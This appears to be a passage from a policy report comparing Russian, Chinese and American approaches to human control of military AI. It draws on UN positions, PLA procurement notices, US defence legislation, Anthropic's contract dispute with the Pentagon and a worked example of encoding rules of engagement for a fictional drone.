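*Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (Nadibaidze, 2022) argues that the race with the United States and China explains only part of Russia's interest in military AI. Russia also has domestic motives, including a very long border to patrol, a shrinking number of soldiers and a smaller defence budget than its main rivals. Another motive is status, because Russian leaders want the other great powers to take the country seriously. They have long cited achievements such as space flight and nuclear weapons as part of what makes Russia a great power. Putin has said that Russia must become one of the global leaders in AI.

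This account also fits the UN papers, where Russia accepts most of the usual controls but objects to rules that other governments wrote without it. In 2025 it complained about discussions held without the major developers of AI-enabled weapons, "including the Russian Federation". A year later it described the summits on responsible military AI as a way for a narrow circle to draft standards and impose them on everyone else. If Russia cared only about keeping its weapons unrestricted, it would have less reason to care who wrote the rules.

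Regime type explains the content of Russia's position less well. V-Dem classifies China as more autocratic than Russia, yet China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones, while Russia rejects any division into "bad" and "good" weapons. Russia's foreign ministry has nonetheless described the two countries' approaches as close, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia and China compare notes on ‘military use of artificial intelligence’*. The Lieber Institute groups Russia with the United States on whether existing law is sufficient. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, likewise judged that Russian thinking about AI is consistent with that of other major powers.

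The wish to spare soldiers, which theorists associate with elected governments, also appears in Russian statements. Yelistratov justified intelligent weapons by saying that they would reduce losses and that human life is the most valuable thing. That may be public relations, but it shows that an autocracy can use this justification too.

The status explanation is also incomplete, because great-power ambition alone doesn't produce Russia's position. France has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, but it co-sponsored a proposal to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control. China also has both, and it proposed its own ban. Nadibaidze's version of the explanation also assumes that Russia feels other powers deny it the recognition it deserves, which is plausible but harder to measure than regime type, which V-Dem scores.

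Material interest is a simpler explanation than status. Zysk suggests that Russia opposes binding rules partly because they could slow its AI development. Russian leaders hope that AI will narrow the gap with NATO faster than matching it weapon for weapon would, and a ban would prevent that, even though it would also limit the countries that are ahead. This explains Russia's refusal of a treaty at least as well as status does. It explains the hostility to words like "traceability" less well, unless Russian diplomats fear that such words will later turn into obligations.

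Status and regime type may also be connected, because a ruler who doesn't face competitive elections might rely more on national greatness to justify his power. Russia has been an autocracy throughout the UN talks, so its record can't show whether a democratic Russia with the same ambitions would have taken a different position.

### Wording and enforcement

The six comparison questions separate the differences in the rules from the differences in who can check them.

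| Question | Russia's published answer | Difference from the US directive |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who acts? | The official who orders the mission; an operator or an "upper-level control system" can intervene | Wording: the US defines an operator as a person |
| 2. At what stage? | Design, testing, planning, use and disposal | Wording: small, apart from the two American reviews |
| 3. Does it bind? | The UN papers don't; the 2022 concept may bind the armed forces | Possibly only publication: the US directive binds the department but allows waivers |
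| 4. Limits on target, place and time | All three are listed as options, with no figures | Wording: the US makes limits on time and area mandatory, also with no figures |
| 5. Who tests and approves? | Testing is recommended; no approving official is named | Procedure: the US names its officials, while Russia may have an unpublished equivalent |
| 6. Who outside can check? | Anyone can read the UN papers; Russia reserves regulation to the state | Enforcement: US legislators can investigate and change the rules |

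Replacing "can" with "must" in the Russian list and deleting the "upper-level control system" would remove most of the difference between the texts on the first, second and fourth questions. The differences on the third and fifth could be differences in secrecy, because an army that buys drones in quantity must have someone who approves them.

The difference on the sixth is more than wording. Russia says it reviews new weapons for legality, but argues that no state has to publish the results. It wants to keep "arbitrary international oversight" out of the UN discussions and to leave the regulation of private companies to each government. In its four papers from 2021 to 2026, Russia never mentions a parliament, a court or an independent auditor as a check on military AI.

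The United States doesn't publish the results of its weapon reviews either, but Congress's watchdog was able to report that Pentagon projects didn't always follow the department's AI guidelines. Russia has a means of enforcement on paper, because its criminal law punishes breaches of humanitarian law, according to the Lieber Institute. But the Institute also notes that Russian operators with full control of their drones have deliberately attacked civilians in Ukraine. A rule that keeps a person in control therefore protects civilians only if someone is willing to prosecute that person.

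## What procurement records ask suppliers to build

Purchasing documents are the written evidence most closely tied to the hardware, and China's PLA has published thousands of them. But most researchers who studied them focused on the PLA's technologies and suppliers, so they reported little about human control.

### From a requirement to a contract

In the United States, a military service usually writes the requirement. A programme office turns it into a solicitation, which invites companies to bid, and then into a contract. The programme's testers check the product against the contract, and separate operational testers try it out with ordinary troops. Congress provides the money and can attach conditions.

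A losing bidder can object too, by protesting to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or suing in the Court of Federal Claims, but only over how the agency ran the competition. Suppose the army bought the Plover, the fictional radar-hunting drone, without a video link. A rival manufacturer could complain that the evaluators misjudged its battery, but a human rights group couldn't use this process to object to the missing video link. Suppliers can also refuse a buyer's terms, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

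In China, a PLA unit or institute posts a notice and companies bid. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the top 15 suppliers were state firms and research institutions with defence ties. But among the 338 suppliers with at least two contracts, companies that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either state firms or research institutions did. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of these companies almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state. The 2,090 notices that included a price totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, which is far too little for a major weapon.

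The Communist Party oversees purchasing through its discipline inspectors and its committees in military units. In July 2023 the military's equipment department publicly asked for tips about corrupt purchasing going back to 2017. Inspectors looking for bribes may catch a rigged tender, but they have no obvious reason to check how often a classifier mistakes a lorry for a radar.

Much less is public about Russia, and outsiders can often learn more by examining recovered drones than by reading Russian tenders. The government plans its weapons purchases in a classified armament programme and places most orders with state-owned firms. Volunteers and small companies have also supplied drones for the war in Ukraine.

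### A self-driving vehicle that disables drones

In November 2024 the PLA's National University of Defense Technology published a notice for a self-driving vehicle to counter small drones. It offered 4.4 million yuan, about $600,000, and gave the supplier 90 days to deliver. The vehicle's radar must detect a drone such as the DJI Phantom 4 at 4 kilometres, its camera must lock on at 3 kilometres, and a microwave device must disable the drone from at least 1.5 kilometres away.

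Stars in the notice mark requirements that a bid must meet. These requirements include the radar's range, a bearing error of at most 0.8 degrees, and an emergency stop that works on board and remotely. The vehicle must also switch quickly between autonomous, remote and manual driving. Other clauses require that an operator can control the radar, camera and microwave device from a distance, with commands arriving within 20 milliseconds and video within 350.

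Much of this supports human control, but it doesn't settle who decides to attack. The emergency stop applies to the vehicle. The university doesn't specify who may switch on the microwave device, or whether software may. The university asks for "target recognition" without setting a minimum success rate or a maximum number of false alarms, and doesn't mention the law of war.

The drone's speed is a weak reason to leave out a human decision in this case. A Phantom 4 flies at up to about 20 metres per second, so it would take at least 75 seconds to fly from 3 kilometres away to 1.5. An operator could look at the video and decide in that time.

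There are more innocent explanations. The university makes the microwave device itself and the supplier only helps install it, so the university's own documents could contain the rules for firing. The two sides must also agree on an acceptance plan within 60 days of the contract taking effect, and that plan could include recognition rates. For safety, the notice cites a Chinese military standard, GJB900, without repeating its contents. The vehicle is meant for research and teaching, and its targets are drones, not people.

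The notice also shows how hard it is to infer a political motive from a technical feature. Rulers who distrust their officers should want remote shutdown, but so would anyone buying a self-driving vehicle that may weigh up to 10 tonnes. A military university in a closed autocracy asked for a video link and an emergency stop, even though video links and abort functions were supposed to indicate that a government answers to voters for civilian deaths.

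### What researchers found in thousands of notices

The largest studies come from CSET, the Georgetown research centre. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick, was published in April 2026 and draws on thousands of AI-related PLA documents from the previous three years. In one, the PLA requested a system that would use a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to command a cluster of uncrewed vehicles. In another, from August 2025, it requested a DeepSeek model to translate, analyse flight paths and compare images. McFaul and Bresnick wanted to know whether American chips help the PLA, so they described the models and the hardware but not who would approve the vehicles' actions.

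In the most detailed study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (February 2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They found the requests using keywords and a language model, which also translated them, and then read a large subset, checking the translations against the Chinese. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

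The February study found no requests for major weapons. It left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later study, which wasn't among the recent reports that CSET listed in September 2026. It is therefore much better evidence about decision-support systems than about weapons that choose their own targets.

Its targeting requests include software to recognise submarines by sound, spot camouflaged people, track ships and help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter. Probasco and colleagues divide targeting into six steps: finding a target, determining its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and when to use it, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most requests cover the first three steps, and a few cover the last. A person would normally approve a strike during the fourth or fifth step, so it isn't surprising that the study describes no approval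 clauses.

The study by Probasco and colleagues doesn't describe any clauses on explainability or legal limits either, but they don't report having searched for any. They do quote error rates, mainly for cameras that guard bases, so PLA buyers can write an error rate into a request when they want one. The study gives no comparable figures for targeting software. The buyers may have left them out, or the study may just not have quoted them.

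*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, describes a requirement closer to human review. A research institute of China's state shipbuilding group wanted an AI tool with functions for scoring its answers and sorting them manually. The tool was for scientific and technical intelligence, so its users would check answers to questions, not proposed strikes.

The table shows the performance measures in the PLA and defence-industry requests. "Not reported" means the published description doesn't mention the item, although the original request might.

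| Request | Range or capacity | Recognition or error rate | Speed | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-drone vehicle, 2024 | Detection at 4 km, lock-on at 3 km, disabling at 1.5 km or more; at least 200 radar targets | No rate for target recognition | Commands within 20 milliseconds, video within 350 | Remote control of vehicle, sensors and microwave device; no rule on who may fire |
| System to control aircraft, 2023–24 | More than 80 aircraft at once, over more than 200 miles | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
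| Security cameras, several requests, 2023–24 | People and small drones beyond 3 km, vehicles beyond 10 km | Fewer than 1 "erroneous capture" in 10 million; up to 97% accuracy on faces seen from the side | Detection in real time | Not reported |
| Shipbuilding institute's AI tools, 2024 | Not reported | Not reported | At least 1,000 characters per second | Manual sorting and evaluation of answers |

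The requests for surveillance tools are the strongest sign of an autocracy's concerns. One was for software to score "personnel" by the number or severity of dangerous websites they had registered on. Others were for tools to recover deleted data from phones or detect gambling. Probasco and colleagues can't tell whether the targets are soldiers or civilians. If they are soldiers, the requests fit the theory that autocrats distrust their own forces, although the US military also monitors its personnel for insider threats.

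These researchers argue that decision-support systems appeal to China's leaders because the leaders distrust their officers. The procurement notices add little support for this argument. The notices the researchers quote are for systems meant to make decisions faster and better informed, which any army would want, and their evidence of distrust comes mostly from other research on the PLA.

Earlier work used procurement records for other purposes. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) used nearly 350 contracts from 2020 to identify suppliers and gaps in American export controls. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) searched more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records for mentions of chips. *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, described a PLA tender for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives.

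### American requests and the shortage of people to write them

The Pentagon and the PLA both want to control many machines at once. Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* (2026) describes two requests from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, that could help a small number of operators direct a much larger number of robots. The PLA's request is for simultaneous control of more than 80 aircraft.

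This goal makes it harder to approve strikes individually in either country. If one operator supervised 80 drones, and each drone needed a decision every ten minutes, the operator would have an average of 7.5 seconds per decision. The buyer would have to hire more operators, require decisions less often, or accept very quick approvals. A human-control requirement that doesn't limit the number of drones per operator allows any of these.

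DARPA's requests are for early research, and senior officials review autonomous weapons later, before formal development. So even if the requests never mentioned approval rules, that wouldn't show that the Pentagon had dropped those rules. A fair comparison would be with Chinese research requests rather than tenders for finished weapons.

American buyers also have trouble writing the requirements. GAO found that policies at the Department of Defense and three other agencies didn't require them to collect lessons from buying AI, so they weren't prepared to share those lessons and were missing chances to reuse good contract terms, including testing requirements. According to GovWin's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*, officials also told GAO that a shortage of data scientists and software engineers made it hard to define requirements and set performance metrics.

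A missing error rate may therefore mean that nobody in the purchasing office knew how to set one. GAO's findings cover AI purchases in general, but the same lack of knowledge could easily affect purchases of targeting software, and it could affect the PLA too. The American case differs in that Congress asked for the review and the public can read about the result.

### The 2026 reorganisation

Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reports that in the summer of 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" to oversee purchases of uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. Putting related programmes under one manager could make it easier to set common test standards, or to push all the programmes through quickly.

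On 30 September Hegseth announced a larger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command with some of the powers of a military service. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Under the memo, dated 30 November, officials are to discuss the command's proposed purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December and choose a commander by 7 January.

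According to Vincent, a new combatant command must be authorised by law. But the memo says that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth may therefore be able to give the project some of the powers sought for it even if Congress refuses to create the command.

Neither change is publicly known to have altered weapons reviews or testing. The directive covers the whole department, so the new command's weapons would need the same senior reviews unless the pending rewrite drops that requirement. Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office threaten the quality of testing more directly.

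The new command could still weaken checks without changing any rule. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed forces and win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. If the same headquarters writes the requirements, buys the drones and is responsible for how fast they arrive, its staff will have less reason to insist on a slow test or an expensive video link. But a command that also has to fight with the drones has a strong reason to want them to work.

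### How to compare notices fairly

The public records of both the United States and China leave out classified notices, which probably include those for the most sensitive weapons. Public notices also don't show what the military ended up using. Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, couldn't establish whether all the products in the Chinese records existed. A notice may omit a rule because a standard, a classified annex or an order to the unit contains it. An American solicitation that doesn't mention human judgment still falls under the Pentagon's directive, and a Chinese notice may fall under an equivalent rule that nobody outside the PLA has seen.

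A fair comparison would start with pairs of notices for the same task, such as disabling small drones. The two notices in each pair should come from similar years and have similar budgets, and should be at the same stage, because a research request naturally contains less than a production contract. Researchers would also need to collect the standards and policies that each notice refers to. Two readers who know the language would then independently answer the same questions about each notice:

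- Who has to approve an attack, and can that person stop it?
- What happens if the link fails?
- What error rates does the buyer accept, and under what test conditions?
- Must the system explain its recommendations?
- Which legal limits or reviews apply?

If 30% of American notices and 10% of Chinese ones contained a human-approval clause, a study would need only about 62 notices from each country to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Finding 62 comparable notices for weapons would be difficult, since even CSET's collection of 9,000 includes none for major weapons. The notices in that collection are also no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues left out citations because the notices are sensitive, though they invite readers to ask about sources.

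Researchers should also compare notices for something unrelated to AI, such as ordinary lorries, because some buyers write longer documents whatever they are buying. For example, 60% of American weapon notices might mention a law, against 15% of Chinese ones. If the figures for lorries were 50% and 5%, the gap between the countries would be 45 percentage points in both cases, and would reflect their general style of drafting rather than a difference in concern about the legality of weapons.

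A comparison of only the United States and China could not separate the effect of regime type from the effects of military experience, wealth and legal tradition. That would need a sample of several democracies and several autocracies, including countries at war and countries outside the American alliances. None of the CSET, Recorded Future or WireScreen studies has such a sample. Their Chinese records were collected to find out what China was buying and from whom, and they have no matching American records.

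## Whether legislatures, courts and suppliers have changed the requirements

If democracy leads armed forces to set stricter requirements for their suppliers, there should be cases in which someone outside the military made it change a requirement. The best-documented attempts are American. So far, Congress has mostly gained the right to be notified of changes, and no outside body has put a new human-control requirement for conventional weapons into American law.

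### What Congress has enacted

Each year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the Pentagon and authorises its spending. Three recent acts deal with autonomy or human control.

| Act | Provision | What it requires | What it leaves to the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | Section 251 | The defense secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and explain why | The content of the change |
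| Fiscal 2025 | Section 1066 | Annual reports to Congress, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Which weapons to approve |
| Fiscal 2025 | Section 1638 | A statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions | How to follow the policy |
| Fiscal 2026 | Section 1061 | Notice to Congress of waivers under the directive | Whether to grant a waiver |

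Section 251 has mattered more since June 2026, when President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. If the department met its deadline of 3 September, the committees should have received a notice by 3 October. But the department only has to notify them after it makes the change, so a rewrite that dropped the senior reviews could take effect before Congress was notified. The notice also doesn't have to be public.

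These provisions would change little about the Plover, the fictional radar-hunting drone. Congress would learn that the Pentagon had approved the drone or waived its review, but none of the four requires a video link, a maximum error rate or an operator.

Reporting can still have an indirect effect, because an official who must explain a waiver to a hostile committee may be less willing to grant it. Congress can also withhold money. The Senate's draft act for fiscal 2027, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has two sections limiting the travel funds of the under secretary for research and engineering, who helps review autonomous weapons. Neither section's title mentions autonomy, but Congress could limit funds in the same way to get an overdue report.

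Section 1638, the nuclear provision, comes closest to requiring human control. It declares a policy but does not prohibit any particular system or set a penalty. A bipartisan group of legislators had sought a stronger measure in 2023, an outright ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

The fiscal 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee of senior officials to form policy on advanced AI, and to create a standard framework for assessing the models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Both could eventually produce stricter tests, but Pentagon officials will decide what the tests measure.

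### The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a text that would regulate the weapons themselves. Several Democrats had introduced bills in the days before. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* defines an autonomous weapon almost exactly as the directive does. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

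The committee based its text mostly on a third bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and added substantial parts of Kelly's. Arms Control Today reports that the Republican majority accepted this text into its draft, which suggests it was more than a gesture by the opposition.

The main provisions appear to be in Sections 1647, 1651 and 1653, the last of which covers human oversight of the use of force. The table compares the committee's requirements with the 2023 directive and applies them to the hardest case, the version of the Plover that searches its area without a communications link.

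| Proposed requirement | Compared with the directive | A Plover with no link |
|---|---|---|
| People exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" | The first phrase is already there; the second is new | The commander who orders the launch might satisfy both |
| Human operators can supervise the weapon | Stricter, because officials can now approve unsupervised weapons | Fails if supervision means following the flight |
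| There is a method of intervention or termination | Firmer than the general principle that AI should be "governable" | Might pass with a self-destruct timer |
| Fail-safes enable manual control | Stricter | Fails, because nobody can take over |
| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | More specific | Fails after launch |
| The system keeps records of target-selection data and logic | More specific than the principle that AI should be "traceable" | Hard to meet, because the drone destroys its own records when it hits |
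| Senior officials review the weapon | The same process, but in law | Still needs two reviews |
| Testers use realistic conditions and adaptive adversaries | Similar, with a role in law for the Pentagon's operational testing office | Must pass the tests |
| A repository records failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | No similar database | The crew may never learn that it hit a lorry |
| AI may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Outside the directive's main subject | Not relevant |

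The committee's text would also require compliance with international law, treaties and rules of engagement, which already bind American forces.

Turning the reviews into law may be the most important change, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but couldn't repeal a statute. The requirements for supervision, manual control and monitoring are the next most important. Read strictly, they would rule out drones that can operate without a radio link, which armies want most when an enemy is jamming.

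The Pentagon's lawyers would probably argue for a looser reading, in which limits set before launch count as supervision. The committee gave them some support by urging the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The same bill would establish a command for robotic and autonomous systems, and the title of another section refers to an "ecosystem" for using AI agents "at scale and speed". The committee apparently wanted both more autonomous weapons and more control over them, which fits the arguments from democratic accountability and military competition about equally well.

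The bill's bans are narrower than they first appear. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill would ban applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which relies on the same undefined phrase as the directive. The nuclear ban covers the decision to launch but not the use of AI to select nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to prohibit in a separate bill, so software could still prepare a target list for a president with minutes to decide. Bloomberg Law reports that the bill would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, but Arms Control Today found this part less specific than other Democratic proposals.

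### More tests, less money for testing

Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. The committee's text would require the office to ensure that autonomous weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions and are robust enough to minimise failures.

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the same office's funding by two-thirds, although its staff would have an additional job. They could test fewer weapons, run fewer trials of each one, or rely on data from the services and the manufacturers. Any of these would make it easier for a classifier that confuses radars with lorries to pass testing, even though the written requirement had become stricter.

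Congress can still restore the money, because the request isn't law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more than the discretionary request in areas the committee considers critical. Its examples include munitions, drones and missile defence but not testing, although it doesn't present the list as complete. The testing office's final budget, as well as the wording on human judgment, will help show whether Congress has tightened control.

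### Why the draft was still not law in December

The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026), but Senate Democrats blocked it on 14 July. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) attributes the vote to their opposition to the administration's handling of the Iran war.

The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that the House also arranged to attach a disputed bill on voter identification. The House version separately orders updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* (Inside Unmanned Systems). Such an order leaves the Pentagon more discretion than a list of features each weapon must have.

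The human-control text was still not secure in the autumn. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include "robust guardrails" in the act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). On 3 December, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining the defence bill with a stopgap spending measure, which Congress needed to pass by 11 December to avoid a government shutdown. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, report that Thune thought the defence bill could pass if it were attached to another bill. Neither his remarks nor the procedural step settles which AI provisions will survive.

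This history is mixed evidence that elected legislators restrain the military. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees attempts to check the Pentagon's policy power in both versions of the bill. But the bill is also one of Congress's few chances to vote on how the president is conducting a war. Democrats used that chance, which delayed human-control rules that members of their own party had written.

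### Anthropic's refusal

A supplier can try to change a requirement by refusing to sell on the buyer's terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The ban on autonomous warfare was stricter than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons that pass review.

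In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Amodei argued that current frontier models weren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the law hadn't caught up with what AI could do in surveillance. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, and didn't rule out using such weapons in the future. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to letting a company decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

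The Pentagon has a point about who should decide. Voters can't remove Amodei, and a company can later drop any limit it imposes. But "lawful" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons when so few statutes set requirements for them and the department can rewrite its own directive. If the two sides agreed about keeping people involved, the main drawback of the clause for the Pentagon would have been the precedent it set.

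The Pentagon then went beyond ending the contract. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The exclusion also restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company on one of them. The judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

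On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk covered by a 2018 law on procurement security. Both rulings can stand because they concern different legal powers. Anthropic was considering seeking further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

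Both cases were about how the government may treat a supplier. Neither required a judge to decide whether a weapon needs an operator, so a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't have changed any drone's specification.

The contracts changed, mostly in the Pentagon's favour. OpenAI announced an agreement within days of Anthropic's refusal. By OpenAI's account, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes to them wouldn't loosen the contract's limits. That would be a useful safeguard, but the standard is still the Pentagon's own, and Anthropic had insisted on a stricter one.

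### Whether a refusal is an effect of democracy

Anthropic's terms came from the company's own policy, not from elected officials. Companies in autocracies sometimes turn down military business too. The Chinese drone maker DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 to keep its products out of combat, although both armies continued to obtain them. However, DJI was refusing two foreign armies, which is much easier than refusing its own government.

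The democratic part of the American case is Anthropic's ability to challenge the government after refusing. It published its reasons, sued the defence department and won in one of two courts. Those options depend on free expression and independent judges. A Chinese company in the same position could decline to bid, but accusing the Central Military Commission of retaliation in court would be much riskier.

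The refusal is therefore evidence about liberal institutions, but it provides little evidence about whether voters restrain the military. It is also incomplete, because the appeals court let the government exclude the company, which may lead other suppliers to conclude that accepting the standard terms is safer.

A refusal also has little effect on a specification if a competitor will do the work. After staff protests in 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, and other companies continued the work. Anthropic's refusal could have a larger effect through Congress. Bloomberg Law connects the dispute to the Senate's draft, which covers both autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. If the draft passes, Anthropic will have helped to start a change that it couldn't obtain by contract.

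### A British inquiry and the government's reply

Legislators can also press for changes through parliamentary inquiries. After a year-long inquiry, the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023. The committee asked the British government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout a weapon's life, and lead international efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications.

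The government replied in February 2024. It declined to adopt an official definition, preferring its existing approach of "context-appropriate human involvement". It promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. That promise covers the decision to launch but allows AI in the warning systems that would inform that decision.

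The committee's recommendations were not binding. Later in 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued its directive on dependable AI, which binds the ministry, but officials appear to have begun work on it before the committee reported. The inquiry may have added to the pressure for a detailed text without determining its contents.

It did force ministers to explain themselves in public, including why they wouldn't define the weapons they were promising to control. Accountability to voters can't fully explain this, because members of the House of Lords are unelected. That may even have helped, since they didn't have to worry about looking weak on defence at the next election.

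### The legislatures of China and Russia

China's National People's Congress has considerable power over the military on paper. It elects the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is responsible to it. Its Standing Committee revised the National Defense Law in 2020, adding space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum to the fields the state must protect, but set no rule about which military decisions a person must make.

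The commission can also issue military regulations without a vote in the congress. A rule on who may authorise a drone strike would probably be one of these regulations. The Party chooses the commission's leaders before the congress votes on them, so the commission's formal responsibility to the congress has little effect.

In 1999 the congress's Standing Committee blocked a government proposal to replace road fees with a fuel tax, when an amendment to the highway law failed by one vote. But members are not publicly known to have blocked or altered any requirement for military AI.

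Russia's State Duma is not publicly known to have changed the defence ministry's 2022 concept for weapons with AI. The Duma can legislate on military matters, and in 2023 it gave the ministry more power over conscripts by approving electronic draft notices that count as delivered even if the recipient never opens them. But the president approves military doctrine, and a 2005 law on parliamentary investigations bars the Duma from investigating the president's activities.

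Russia's or China's legislature could have changed a requirement without outsiders noticing. The Duma considers the secret parts of the budget in closed session, and many members of China's National People's Congress come from the armed forces and could raise objections privately. But a secret amendment would still differ from what the US Senate committee did in June 2026, when it published requirements the Pentagon hadn't asked for. Until the US Congress enacts those requirements, the proven difference is in who can propose and debate a rule, and the binding rules on the weapons have changed much less.

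## Rules of engagement, weapons reviews and legal liability

Existing law limits what any weapon may attack, even where legislators have written no rule for AI. Armed forces apply that law through legal reviews of new weapons and through rules of engagement, and courts can punish people who break it. Regime type could affect which laws a state accepts, whether its forces obey them, or whether outsiders can tell whether they do.

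### Turning a rule of engagement into software

American soldiers who invaded Iraq in 2003 carried a card with their rules of engagement. Before attacking, they needed positive identification, which the card defined as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". A soldier without that certainty had to ask the next higher commander. The card also forbade attacks on hospitals, schools and mosques, among other places, except in self-defence.

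Suppose a staff officer has to load similar rules into the Plover, the fictional radar-hunting drone. The table separates what its software could check from what a person would have to judge.

| Part of the rule | What software can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Positive identification | Whether the object looks and transmits like a listed radar | Whose radar it is, and how certain "reasonable certainty" is |
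| Hostile act, a common basis for firing in self-defence | Whether the radar has switched from searching the sky to guiding a missile | Whether it is threatening anyone or taking part in an exercise |
| No strikes near protected sites | Whether the target is within 500 metres of a listed site | Whether the list is complete, and whether a site has lost its protection |
| Ask a higher commander when unsure | Whether the classifier's score falls in a doubtful range | What the answer should be, if the drone has a link to ask through |

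The classifier's score can't simply stand in for "reasonable certainty", because the chance that a marked object is a radar also depends on the traffic. If the officers decide that reasonable certainty means 95%, the highest false-alarm rate they can accept is

f = 0.05hR / 0.95C

where h is the share of radars the drone detects, R the number of radars and C the number of civilian vehicles. With 5 radars, 200 lorries and a detection rate of 70%, the limit is about 0.092%. The Plover's stricter setting has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it narrowly fails. If half the lorries left, the limit would double and the same setting would pass. An engineer can fix the threshold, but an intelligence officer has to estimate the number of lorries, and the estimate has to stay roughly right until the drone attacks.

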